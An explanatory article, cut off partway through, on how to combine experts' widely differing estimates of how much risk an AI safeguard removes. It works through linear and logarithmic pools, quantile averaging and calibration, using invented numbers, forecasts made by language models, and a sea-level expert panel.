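# Combining experts' conflicting estimates of how much risk an AI safeguard removes

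## Why estimates of what a safeguard does have to be combined

An AI safeguard is a measure that makes it harder for an AI system, or a person using one, to cause serious harm. Developers build some safeguards into the service around a model. A misuse classifier, for instance, is a second program that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those that appear to seek or give help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Access controls limit a model, or its riskier abilities, to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Other safeguards operate outside the AI company. For example, firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they order, so that an attacker who gets a design from a model still cannot get the material.

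AI safeguards cost money and get in the way of some legitimate users. Whether one is worth having depends largely on the risk it removes, which is how much it lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe. If the chance of some catastrophe is 3 in 10,000 a year without the safeguard and 1 in 10,000 with it, the risk removed is 2 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can measure that number directly, so companies and governments ask experts, whose answers often differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Anyone who wants to act on these answers has to combine them somehow, and different methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same safeguard is worth having.

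### Why tests do not settle the matter

Catastrophes are too rare for their frequency to show whether a safeguard works. If a safeguard halves the annual risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent, so ten years without one are almost no evidence that the safeguard works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with flood insurance, where actuaries can check their models against flood records. The AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models.

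Developers can score a model on a test of virology knowledge, or hire people to attack a classifier and count how many attempts it stops, but neither result alone shows how much risk a safeguard removes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are only inputs to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who the attackers are, whom they target and what route they take. The share of attacks a classifier stops is also only an input. A classifier that stops 99 per cent of test attacks might remove nearly all the risk or very little of it, depending on how many people with harmful intentions would have tried, how many of them would have succeeded with the model's help, whether the people it stops move to another model, and whether the 1 per cent of attacks that get through come from the most skilled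 people.

Evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is also limited, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though open to some attacks. They also report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate, and that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards.

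Jackson and colleagues think reliance on expert judgement is growing partly to compensate for evaluations that do not measure what a risk model needs, and they are wary of relying on it too heavily. Experts struggle to give informed answers without data to start from, and few people know both a field such as biosecurity and how current AI systems work.

### The regulatory demand for estimates

European regulation has made this a practical problem. The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance by following the Code, which is optional, or by other means. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission scheduled to start a year later.

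The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (roughly, a risk that could reach across society) using "at least state-of-the-art" methods. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a word such as "moderate", or a cell in a grid of likelihood against impact. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for the chance that someone circumvents or disables the safeguards. To choose that margin sensibly, a company needs some idea of how uncertain the safeguard's effect is, which a word like "moderate" does not convey.

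Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which methods are state of the art. They list combining test results, incident records and expert estimates as an open problem. The two leading proposals they compare use quite different ways of building risk models, but both need numbers from experts.

### Why ratings are not enough: the 2024 survey

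In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed specialists about 27 safeguards, ranging from input and output filtering to protection for whistleblowers. Of the 303 specialists they approached, 76 completed the survey. For each of four areas of risk, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce the risk. Incident reporting came out best, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing, depending on the area. For filtering, between 51 and 84 per cent agreed.

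These percentages are shares of people and cannot be converted into amounts of risk removed. If all 76 respondents believed a filter would cut some risk by 2 per cent, they could all agree that it works, and it would score 100. If half of them believed an audit would cut the same risk by 90 per cent and the other half thought it useless, the audit would score 50, even though the average expected reduction would be 45 per cent, more than twenty times the filter's. The survey also gives no starting level of risk to which a reduction could be applied. Respondents could answer "I don't know" or explain a rating in a written comment, but the scale did not record the size of an effect or a range around it.

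Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies implemented it well and that a capable regulator supervised them. Several respondents objected that everything depended on these assumptions, and Uuk and colleagues accept that the answers may overstate what the measures would achieve in practice. They did not set out to estimate how much risk each measure removes, and they warn against treating agreement as a case for adoption, since the survey largely left out costs. Their results are a reasonable guide to which measures specialists favoured in 2024 and can help a regulator decide what to examine first, but they cannot show whether even the top-ranked measure is worth its cost.

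Later studies collected probabilities. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain capabilities. Participants also estimated the risk with various safeguards in place, and subtracting these estimates from the ones without safeguards gives the risk removed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also compares the likelihood of catastrophic harm with and without "pragmatic mitigations", but it treats them as a package, so its figures cannot show how much any single safeguard contributes.

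### One expert's answer

A single probability does not show how sure the expert is, so analysts often ask for a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, called an elicited distribution. The expert usually states it as three percentiles. In the expert's judgment, there is a 1-in-20 chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, an even chance that it is below the 50th percentile, or median, and a 1-in-20 chance that it is above the 95th percentile.

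Suppose two experts estimate how much risk a classifier removes. The first thinks it is most likely about 1 in 100,000 a year, but could well be ten times more or less. The second has the same median but is much less sure, allowing for a factor of a hundred each way.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surer expert | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 37,500 |
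| Less sure expert | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The mean is the average of all the values the expert considers possible, each weighted by its probability. A consistent expert who could give an analyst only one number to summarize the whole distribution would give the mean, and comparisons of costs with expected benefits use it too. The two experts' means differ almost twentyfold, even though they give the same median.

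This is because these distributions are skewed, stretching much further upwards than downwards. As a simplified example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a safeguard removes a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it removes a risk of 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about eleven times larger, and over 90 per cent of it comes from the less likely possibility. Low values cannot pull the mean down as much, because the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in ten million is tiny compared with the high values.

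The means in the table depend on the assumption that the risk removed follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The mean then equals the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread and equals ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645. For the surer expert, σ is 1.40 and the multiplier is about 2.7. For the other, σ is 2.80 and the multiplier is about 50. Doubling σ quadruples the exponent, so the ratio of the mean to the median rises quickly as the spread grows.

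For the less sure expert, nearly nine-tenths of the mean therefore comes from values above the 95th percentile, a part of the distribution that the analyst supplied by choosing a curve and the expert never described. The expert did state a tail percentile such as the 95th, but it serves a different purpose. It shows a decision-maker how large the effect could plausibly be, while the mean gives its average size.

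### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

The spread of one expert's distribution reflects that person's uncertainty, while disagreement is a difference between people. The two are easy to confuse when an analyst plots everything on one chart. In the epidemic study, for example, the "median specialist" figure of 0.3 per cent is the middle of 46 answers, and it does not show how confident any of the specialists felt.

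A chart of the overall range can look much the same for two panels whose members disagree to very different degrees. On one panel, every member might give the same wide distribution, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. On another, half the members might be nearly certain of the low figure and half nearly certain of the high one. The first panel's members agree, and only new research will narrow their answer. On the second panel, at least half the members must be badly wrong, so an analyst would do well to find out why they differ before averaging their estimates.

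Sometimes the members disagree because they have different evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts made around a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Respondents' forecasts of biological risk became notably less spread out after they learned the trial's results. But they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so some of the change may have been deference to the group.

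Experts with the same evidence can still have different causal models, or accounts of how one event leads to another. Suppose an attack has three steps, and two experts agree that an attacker with AI help has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each. One treats the steps as independent and multiplies the chances, which gives 1 in 1,000. The other thinks that an attacker good enough for the first step will manage the rest, which gives 1 in 10. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, although they agree on the chance of success at each step. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified because the capabilities of language models tend to rise together.

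Estimates can also differ because of how the question is worded. "Catastrophe" means more than 100,000 deaths in the epidemic study, while *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as examples, and its question covers five years instead of one. An expert may take "with the safeguard" to mean the safeguard as designed or as a hurried company would run it, and may or may not assume that other safeguards are already in place. An analyst can often remove gaps that come from wording by asking again more precisely, since they don't reflect disagreement about the world.

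### Ways of handling the spread

Some disagreement usually remains after all this. In *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*, Clemen and Winkler (1999) divide the methods for combining estimates into mathematical rules and behavioural approaches, in which the experts interact. They conclude that no single process is best in all circumstances.

A pool is a rule that combines several probability distributions into one. The linear pool takes a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities, so a possibility that only one expert takes seriously stays in the result at a reduced weight. The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric average and rescales it to total one, which favours values that all the experts find credible. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts on seed questions with known answers and gives more weight to those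 who do well. Behavioural consensus relies on structured discussion or on a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The analyst can also keep the experts' estimates separate and work through the decision once for each expert, so that the decision-maker can see whose judgement would change the decision.

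## Three experts and one safeguard: the linear and the logarithmic pool

This section uses an invented example, with round numbers so that readers can check each step with a calculator. Three experts, A, B and C, estimate the annual risk of catastrophe that a misuse classifier removes. A expects most of the people the classifier stops to switch to another model, and gives a median of 1 in 100,000. B gives a median of 1 in 10,000. C believes that a few capable attackers depend on this particular model, and gives a median of 1 in 1,000.

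All three experts give lognormal distributions as wide as the surer expert's in the previous section. The 95th percentile is ten times the median and the 5th percentile is a tenth of it, so σ is again 1.40 and the mean is 2.66 times the median.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the classifier removes more than 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.000027 | 0.00004% |
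| B | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00027 | 0.05% |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 5% |

The last column describes the far tail, where the classifier would prevent more than one catastrophe a century. (A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so each expert strictly gives some probability to a risk above 1, which is impossible. Even for C it is less than one in a million.)

### The linear pool

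With weights that add up to one, the density of the linear pool is

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

The density fᵢ(x) measures how concentrated expert i's probability is near x. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces the linear pool to Stone in 1961. An analyst who believes one of the experts has the right distribution, but cannot tell which, arrives at the same formula. Each weight is then the probability that the corresponding expert is right.

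The linear pool averages the experts' means and probabilities in the same way as their densities. At equal weights the pooled mean is (0.0000266 + 0.000266 + 0.00266) / 3 = 0.00099, or about 1 in 1,000 a year, and C accounts for 90 per cent of it. The pooled chance that the classifier removes more than 1 per cent a year is 1.7 per cent, almost all of it from C, who puts that chance at 5 per cent and has a third of the weight.

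The pool's 95th percentile is the value that has, averaged across the experts, a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, not the average of their 95th percentiles. That value is 0.0044. C gives a 14.5 per cent chance of exceeding it, B gives 0.3 per cent and A almost zero, which average to about 5 per cent. The same method gives a 99th percentile of 0.014. The median is still 1 in 10,000, because A and C lie equally far from B on a logarithmic scale. The pool's mean is therefore about ten times its median.

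The pool is wider than any of the three distributions that went into it. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, give the formula for its variance (the square of the standard deviation):

variance of the pool = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

In this formula, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of expert i's distribution, and μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the average variance within the experts' distributions, and the second is the variance between their means.

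Measured in powers of ten, each expert's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.61, so the within-expert variance is 0.37. The distributions are centred at −5, −4 and −3, so the between-expert variance is 0.67. The total variance is 1.04, nearly two-thirds of it from disagreement, and the pool's standard deviation is about 1.02. On the original scale, the same formula attributes nine-tenths of the variance to the spread within experts, because C's distribution is so wide in absolute terms that its variance dominates the total.

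### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities instead of adding them, after raising each to the power of its weight. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, write it as

f(x) = t × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

where t is the constant that makes the total probability one.

With lognormal distributions the result has a simple form. Apart from terms that do not affect the shape, the logarithm of expert i's density (measured along ln x) is −(ln x − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ², with μᵢ now the logarithm of the expert's median. A weighted geometric average of the densities is a weighted average of these logarithms, and a weighted average of quadratic curves is another quadratic curve. The pool is therefore lognormal too, with

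1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ² and μ = σ² × Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ²

A, B and C share the same σ, so the logarithmic pool keeps it. The pool's μ is the plain average of the three logarithms, which is the logarithm of 1 in 10,000, so the pool is exactly B's distribution. Its mean is 0.00027, its 95th percentile is 0.0010 and its 99th percentile is 0.0026. Under it, the chance that the classifier removes more than 1 per cent a year is about 0.05 per cent. The linear pool's mean is 3.7 times as large, and its chance of an effect above 1 per cent is more than 30 times as large.

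The upper tail shrinks because A regards those values as almost impossible. At a risk reduction of 1 in 100, C's density on the logarithmic scale is about 25 per cent of its peak, B's is 0.4 per cent and A's is 0.0005 per cent. The arithmetic average of these is nearly 9 per cent. The geometric average is 0.2 per cent, and rescaling raises it only to 0.4 per cent, the same as B's.

The disagreement between A and C does not affect the logarithmic pool's width. If A's median fell tenfold to 1 in a million and C's rose tenfold to 1 in 100, the logarithmic pool would still be B's distribution, while the linear pool's mean would rise ninefold, to about 0.009. A decision-maker who saw only the logarithmic pool could not tell whether the experts disagreed sharply or all agreed with B.

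Cancelling disagreement in this way is sometimes right. If A has studied how quickly attackers move between models, A's low density at high values is evidence against those values, and a rule that ignores it wastes information. But if A has overlooked the attackers C has in mind, multiplying by A's density carries that oversight into the combined estimate.

### When one expert becomes surer

Suppose expert A reads a new report, keeps the median of 1 in 100,000 and halves σ to 0.70, while B and C leave their estimates unchanged. A's 95th percentile falls from ten times the median to about three times.

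In the logarithmic pool, each expert's influence on the centre is wᵢ/σᵢ², the weight divided by the variance. Halving A's σ quarters its variance, so A now has four times the influence of B or C, and two-thirds of the total, up from one-third. The centre moves from −4 to −4.5 in powers of ten, a median of about 1 in 32,000. The pool's σ narrows to 0.99, and its mean falls about fivefold, to 0.00005. The chance of an effect above 1 per cent drops from 1 in 2,000 to about 3 in a billion.

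The linear pool's mean goes from 0.000986 to 0.000981. A's density is now taller and narrower, but it still holds one-third of the pooled probability, because each expert's density has a total area of one however narrow it is. In the logarithmic pool, even with equal weights, an expert's influence depends partly on how sure they say they are. That is reasonable if the surer expert knows more, but it also gives more influence to an expert who is merely overconfident.

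The linear pool also responds to changes in confidence. If C, the most alarmed expert, is the one who halves σ, C's mean falls from 0.0027 to 0.0013, because less of C's probability lies at very high values. The linear pool's mean estimate of the benefit then drops by almost half, to 0.00052, while the logarithmic pool moves towards C and its mean nearly doubles, also to 0.00052.

Carvalho and colleagues describe the extreme form of the logarithmic pool's sensitivity. The pool gives positive probability only to values that every expert considers possible, since zero raised to any positive power is zero. Suppose A rules out any effect above 1 in 1,000. This hardly changes A's own distribution, which had only 0.05 per cent of its probability above that value. But the logarithmic pool's probability of an effect above 1 in 1,000 falls from 5 per cent to zero, and it would be zero even if A's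 weight were 0.01. In the linear pool, that probability stays at about 18 per cent.

An analyst can prevent an outright veto by forbidding zeros or by excluding an expert whose range is implausibly narrow. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a very concentrated distribution has a similar but milder effect, which is harder to notice. They also review ways of choosing the weights when nobody knows which experts are more reliable. One is to pick the weights that make the pooled distribution as diffuse as possible. This limits the influence of an overconfident expert, but it may not give a unique set of weights.

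### Averaging percentiles

Analysts often use a simpler method than either pool, called quantile averaging. They average the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles separately. The result, unlike that of either pool, depends on the scale used to express the estimates.

On the original scale, the average median in the example is (0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.001) / 3 = 0.00037, and the average 95th percentile is ten times that. The result is a lognormal distribution with the same σ as before and a median nearly four times B's. If the analyst averages the logarithms of the percentiles instead, the result is B's distribution again, with a median of 1 in 10,000.

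| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Chance of more than 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.00010 | 0.00099 | 0.0044 | 0.014 | 1.7% |
| Quantile averaging, original scale | 0.00037 | 0.00099 | 0.0037 | 0.0096 | 0.9% |
| Quantile averaging, logarithmic scale | 0.00010 | 0.00027 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 0.05% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.00010 | 0.00027 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 0.05% |

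The methods in the first two rows always give the same mean. The mean of a distribution is the average of all its percentiles, so averaging the experts' percentiles also averages their means. Comparing expected benefit with cost therefore gives the same result under either method, though the tails differ.

The last two rows agree only because the experts share the same σ. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains why. When distributions differ only in location and scale, quantile averaging preserves their common shape and averages their locations and scales. Lognormal distributions differ only in these two ways once the analyst takes logarithms. When A becomes more certain, quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale leaves the median unchanged and makes the new σ the average of 0.70, 1.40 and 1.40.

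| Mean of the combined distribution | All equally sure | A halves σ | C halves σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.00099 | 0.00098 | 0.00052 |
| Quantile averaging, original scale | 0.00099 | 0.00098 | 0.00052 |
| Quantile averaging, logarithmic scale | 0.00027 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.00027 | 0.00005 | 0.00052 |

Quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale is thus much less sensitive than the logarithmic pool to which experts are confident. But it is equally insensitive to disagreement, since moving A and C further apart by equal factors does not change the result. For risks that span several powers of ten, "we averaged the experts' percentiles" is incomplete unless it states the scale. Averaging on the linear and logarithmic scales gives results that differ here by a factor of 3.7 in the mean and nearly 20 in the chance of an effect above 1 per cent.

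### Single probabilities and the geometric mean of odds

In many surveys, experts give only one probability, not a distribution. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. If one expert gives an event a probability of 1 per cent and another gives 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is 1 to √(99 × 9), or about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2 per cent. The arithmetic average of the two probabilities is 5.5 per cent.

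This is the example in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post that argues against the geometric mean. Someone who knows nothing about the subject does not know which of the two experts to trust. If they give each expert an even chance of being right, the rules of probability require an estimate of 5.5 per cent, which is half of 1 per cent plus half of 10 per cent. The geometric mean needs some other justification, for example that both experts are reading the same evidence and each is as likely to overestimate the odds by a given factor as to underestimate them by that factor.

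For very small probabilities, odds and probabilities are almost equal. If A, B and C gave only their means, the geometric mean of odds would be 0.00027 and the arithmetic average 0.00099, the same gap as between the logarithmic and linear pools.

### What each pool preserves

Theorists have tried to settle the choice by listing properties a sensible rule should have and checking which rules have them. One is marginalisation, which requires that the analyst get the same answer whether they combine the experts' whole distributions and then read off an event's probability, or combine the experts' probabilities for that event directly.

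The linear pool passes because it gives a 1.7 per cent chance of an effect above 1 per cent whether we combine the experts' full distributions or just their chances of that event. The logarithmic pool fails. Reading the chance off the combined distribution gives 0.05 per cent, but taking the geometric mean of the odds from the experts' own chances (0.00004, 0.05 and 5 per cent) gives 0.02 per cent. The logarithmic pool's answer therefore depends on how finely the questionnaire divided up the possibilities.

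McConway proved in 1981 that, with three or more possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy marginalisation. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) states a related theorem from Dietrich and List that linear pools are the only rules that are "independent" and preserve unanimous opinions. A rule is independent if the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

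Suppose everyone agrees that a new result is ten times more likely if the event will happen than if it won't. The analyst could update the pooled probability, or ask each expert to update and then pool again. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same probability.

For the experts who gave 1 and 10 per cent, the geometric mean of odds gives 25 per cent whether the analyst pools before or after the experts update. The linear pool gives 37 per cent if the analyst pools first, and 31 per cent if the experts update first, to 9 and 53 per cent. As Carvalho and colleagues recount, Genest and colleagues proved in the 1980s that among pools of this kind only the logarithmic one gives the same result in either order.

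The linear pool has a good defence here, because the 31 per cent comes from keeping the weights equal after the evidence has arrived. That evidence was more likely under the 10 per cent estimate than under the 1 per cent estimate. If the weights are the experts' chances of being right, they should therefore move from 50–50 to about 64–36 in favour of the 10 per cent expert, and updating first then also gives 37 per cent. External Bayesianity thus counts against a linear pool with fixed weights, but much less against an analyst who treats the weights as beliefs and revises them.

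The logarithmic pool also keeps two events independent when all the experts treat them as independent. Suppose an attack has two steps, which both experts treat as independent. One expert gives each step a 10 per cent chance of success, and the other gives each 50 per cent. The linear pool gives 30 per cent for each step and 13 per cent for both, more than the 9 per cent that independence implies. The logarithmic pool gives 25 per cent for each step and 6.25 per cent for both, which is 25 per cent of 25 per cent. The dependence in the linear pool is still reasonable, because someone unsure which expert is right would take success at the first step as evidence for the higher estimate, and so raise the chance of success at the next step.

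Only linear pools satisfy marginalisation and only logarithmic pools are externally Bayesian, so a rule can have both properties only if it gives one expert all the weight, which defeats the purpose of a panel. In their review, McAndrew and colleagues found no established normative theory of how to combine experts, and found that researchers compare methods by their accuracy instead.

### Whether pools are too wide or too narrow

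A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A linear pool, which averages forecasters' probabilities, is not calibrated even when each forecaster is, and its calibration error is always in the same direction.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves this by looking at where outcomes fall within the forecasts. If a forecaster is calibrated, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. An outcome's percentile in a linear pool is the average of its percentiles in the experts' distributions. When those percentiles differ, their averages bunch towards the middle. Too few outcomes then land in the pool's tails, so the tails are too fat.

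Averaging has the same problem with yes-or-no events. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that any average of two or more distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and less decisive than it should be. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two experts each see an independent clue that alone justifies a forecast of 80 per cent. The average of their forecasts is 80 per cent, but the two clues together give odds of 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is 94 per cent.

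The geometric mean of odds also gives 80 per cent, so it does not solve the problem. To reach 94 per cent, the analyst would have to give each expert a weight of one, so that the weights add up to two and the odds multiply. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues more generally that averaging makes inefficient use of forecasts based on different information, as when one analyst follows the local news in Russia and another follows it in the United States. But if both experts had seen the same clue, 80 per cent would be right and 94 per cent far too high. The correct weights depend on how much evidence the experts share, and experts on AI risk have often read the same few papers.

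If linear pools are too wide, a narrower method might do better. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argue for quantile averaging, which has the same mean as the linear pool and a lower variance. In their tests on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging did better when the linear pool was underconfident, as one would expect, and also when it was overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, attributes the second result partly to the shape of the quantile average, which has more probability on moderate deviations from the centre and less in the tails. The review also reports Busetti's finding that quantile averaging beat both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

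The opposing argument is that most experts are not calibrated. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, examined 49 expert studies done since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 questions whose answers were known. Only 26 per cent of the experts passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy. An expert fails this test if their stated percentiles fit the answers so badly that chance would produce such a mismatch less than 5 per cent of the time.

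Cooke then applied the same test to the combined distributions. It rejected the equally weighted linear pool in 2 of the 49 studies and quantile averaging in 28. In 15 of those 28, a mismatch that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Quantile averaging gave much narrower distributions, which were too narrow in most studies. In a study on oil, the linear pool passed comfortably, while the quantile average was among the worst in the set.

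Cooke has a stake in the argument, having invented a rival method that weights experts by tested performance. But the equally weighted linear pool passed about as often as Cooke's method, so the result does not depend on those weights. Cooke also accepts quantile averaging for interpolation. If experts have described how widely a pollution plume spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres, averaging the percentiles is a reasonable way to estimate the spread at 15.

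The two sets of evidence come from different kinds of forecasting. Professional economists forecast growth and inflation repeatedly and see how they did. Most of Cooke's panels met once, on subjects such as volcanoes, disease and ice sheets, where experts get less practice at stating percentiles. A panel on AI safeguards is more like Cooke's panels. Gneiting and Ranjan themselves think the linear pool works well in practice largely because its input distributions are so often too narrow, and its extra width makes up for this. The extra width may not be enough. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* finds that a linear pool becomes more underconfident as its members' means spread apart, but can remain overconfident if the members are overconfident.

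In the constructed panel, A's 90 per cent range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and C's from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The ranges touch at a single point, so the true value almost certainly lies outside at least one of them. On one question this could be bad luck, since a calibrated expert's 90 per cent range misses the true value one time in ten. But two calibrated experts' ranges can fail to overlap on at most a fifth of questions, so if A and C disagreed like this more often, at least one of them would have to be overconfident. B's distribution, which is also the logarithmic pool, would then be a doubtful summary of the panel, because it is as narrow as A's and C's.

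When outcomes arrive regularly, analysts can use past results to correct the width of the linear pool. Ranjan and Gneiting propose passing the pool through a curve fitted to those results. Wu and Griffin let the correction change over time and tested it on nine exchange rates and US inflation. It improved calibration, and accuracy improved most where the original forecasts had been badly calibrated. Analysts cannot fit such a curve for AI catastrophes because there are no past results.

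### A test on language-model forecasts

The largest recent comparison of linear and log-odds pooling uses language models as the forecasters. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (September 2026), Peng, Luo and colleagues asked whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They took forecasts from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of models on yes-or-no questions about future events. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 shared questions. In each group, they used the most accurate model as the benchmark and combined the others in pairs, for a total of 1,121 pairs.

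Peng and colleagues combined each pair in several ways. Two rules used equal weights. One averaged the probabilities, and the other averaged the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. For two more rules, they fitted the weights on half of the questions, without requiring the weights to add up to one. They then scored all the rules on the other half, measuring accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

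| | Pairs that match or beat the benchmark | Pairs within 5% of the benchmark's score | Pairs at least as accurate as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |

With equal weights, the two rules performed about equally well. The linear pool matched the benchmark slightly more often, and the log-odds pool came within 5 per cent of it slightly more often. Learning the weights made much more difference than the choice of rule, especially for the linear pool. The learned linear pool was also at least as well calibrated as the benchmark for 69 per cent of pairs, against 26 per cent for the learned log-odds pool. This is probably because linear weights that add up to less than one lower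 every forecast, which helps if the models overestimate how often things happen, whereas log-odds weights can only push forecasts towards or away from 50 per cent. Peng and colleagues found that correcting each model separately would not generally explain the gains.

Adding more models helped little. With learned linear weights, at least one pair of models matched or beat the benchmark in 11 of the 16 groups. At least one set of three did so in 12 groups, and at least one set of four and one of five did so in 11. These counts somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Peng and colleagues used the test questions themselves to identify the successful combinations, while a user would have to choose the models beforehand.

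The test tells an analyst of catastrophic risk less than its size suggests, partly because each set of weights depends on some 500 or more questions with known answers. The Brier score also barely penalizes the errors that matter most for rare events. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who gives 1 in 10,000 scores on average only 0.0009² worse than one who gives the true probability, a difference of less than a millionth of a point. The benchmark models' scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.111 on politics and from 0.210 to 0.247 on finance, so a rule could be wrong by a factor of ten about every catastrophe and still rank first.

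## Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets: weighting experts by tested performance

Peng and colleagues could fit weights for language models because each model had answered hundreds of questions with known outcomes. No scientist has a comparable record of predicting how ice sheets melt over a century. Cooke's classical model instead weights experts in a linear pool by how they answer a few seed questions with known answers. Two studies have used this method to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100. A dispute over the earlier study was about how much of its tail estimate came from the experts rather than the analysts.

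### The two panels

*An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) describes a panel that began in 2010 with invitations to 26 leading experts. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. Each expert gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for how fast each ice sheet (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica) would be raising sea level in 2100. There were only four seed questions, fewer than Bamber and Aspinall would have liked. A typical one asked how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost per square metre in 2009–10.

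For the later study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 experts in 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London. The experts estimated snowfall, surface run-off and the flow of ice into the sea for each ice sheet, under 2 °C and 5 °C of warming, at four dates from 2050 to 2300. They also judged how likely extremes are to occur together, for example how likely run-off in Greenland is to exceed its 95th percentile if ice flow exceeds its own. They answered 16 seed questions from glaciology as well. The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered them alone, and few changed their answers after seeing provisional results on the second day. The analysts excluded two experts who had misunderstood a definition or a baseline, leaving 20.

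Good seed questions are hard to write. As Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) explain in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, the best ones ask for predictions in the experts' own field that someone can soon check. Questions about the past, or about a neighbouring field, are easier to find but are a less direct test of the skill the analyst needs. (Seed questions about AI have problems of their own, which come up later with the biosecurity forecasts.)

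### From answers to weights

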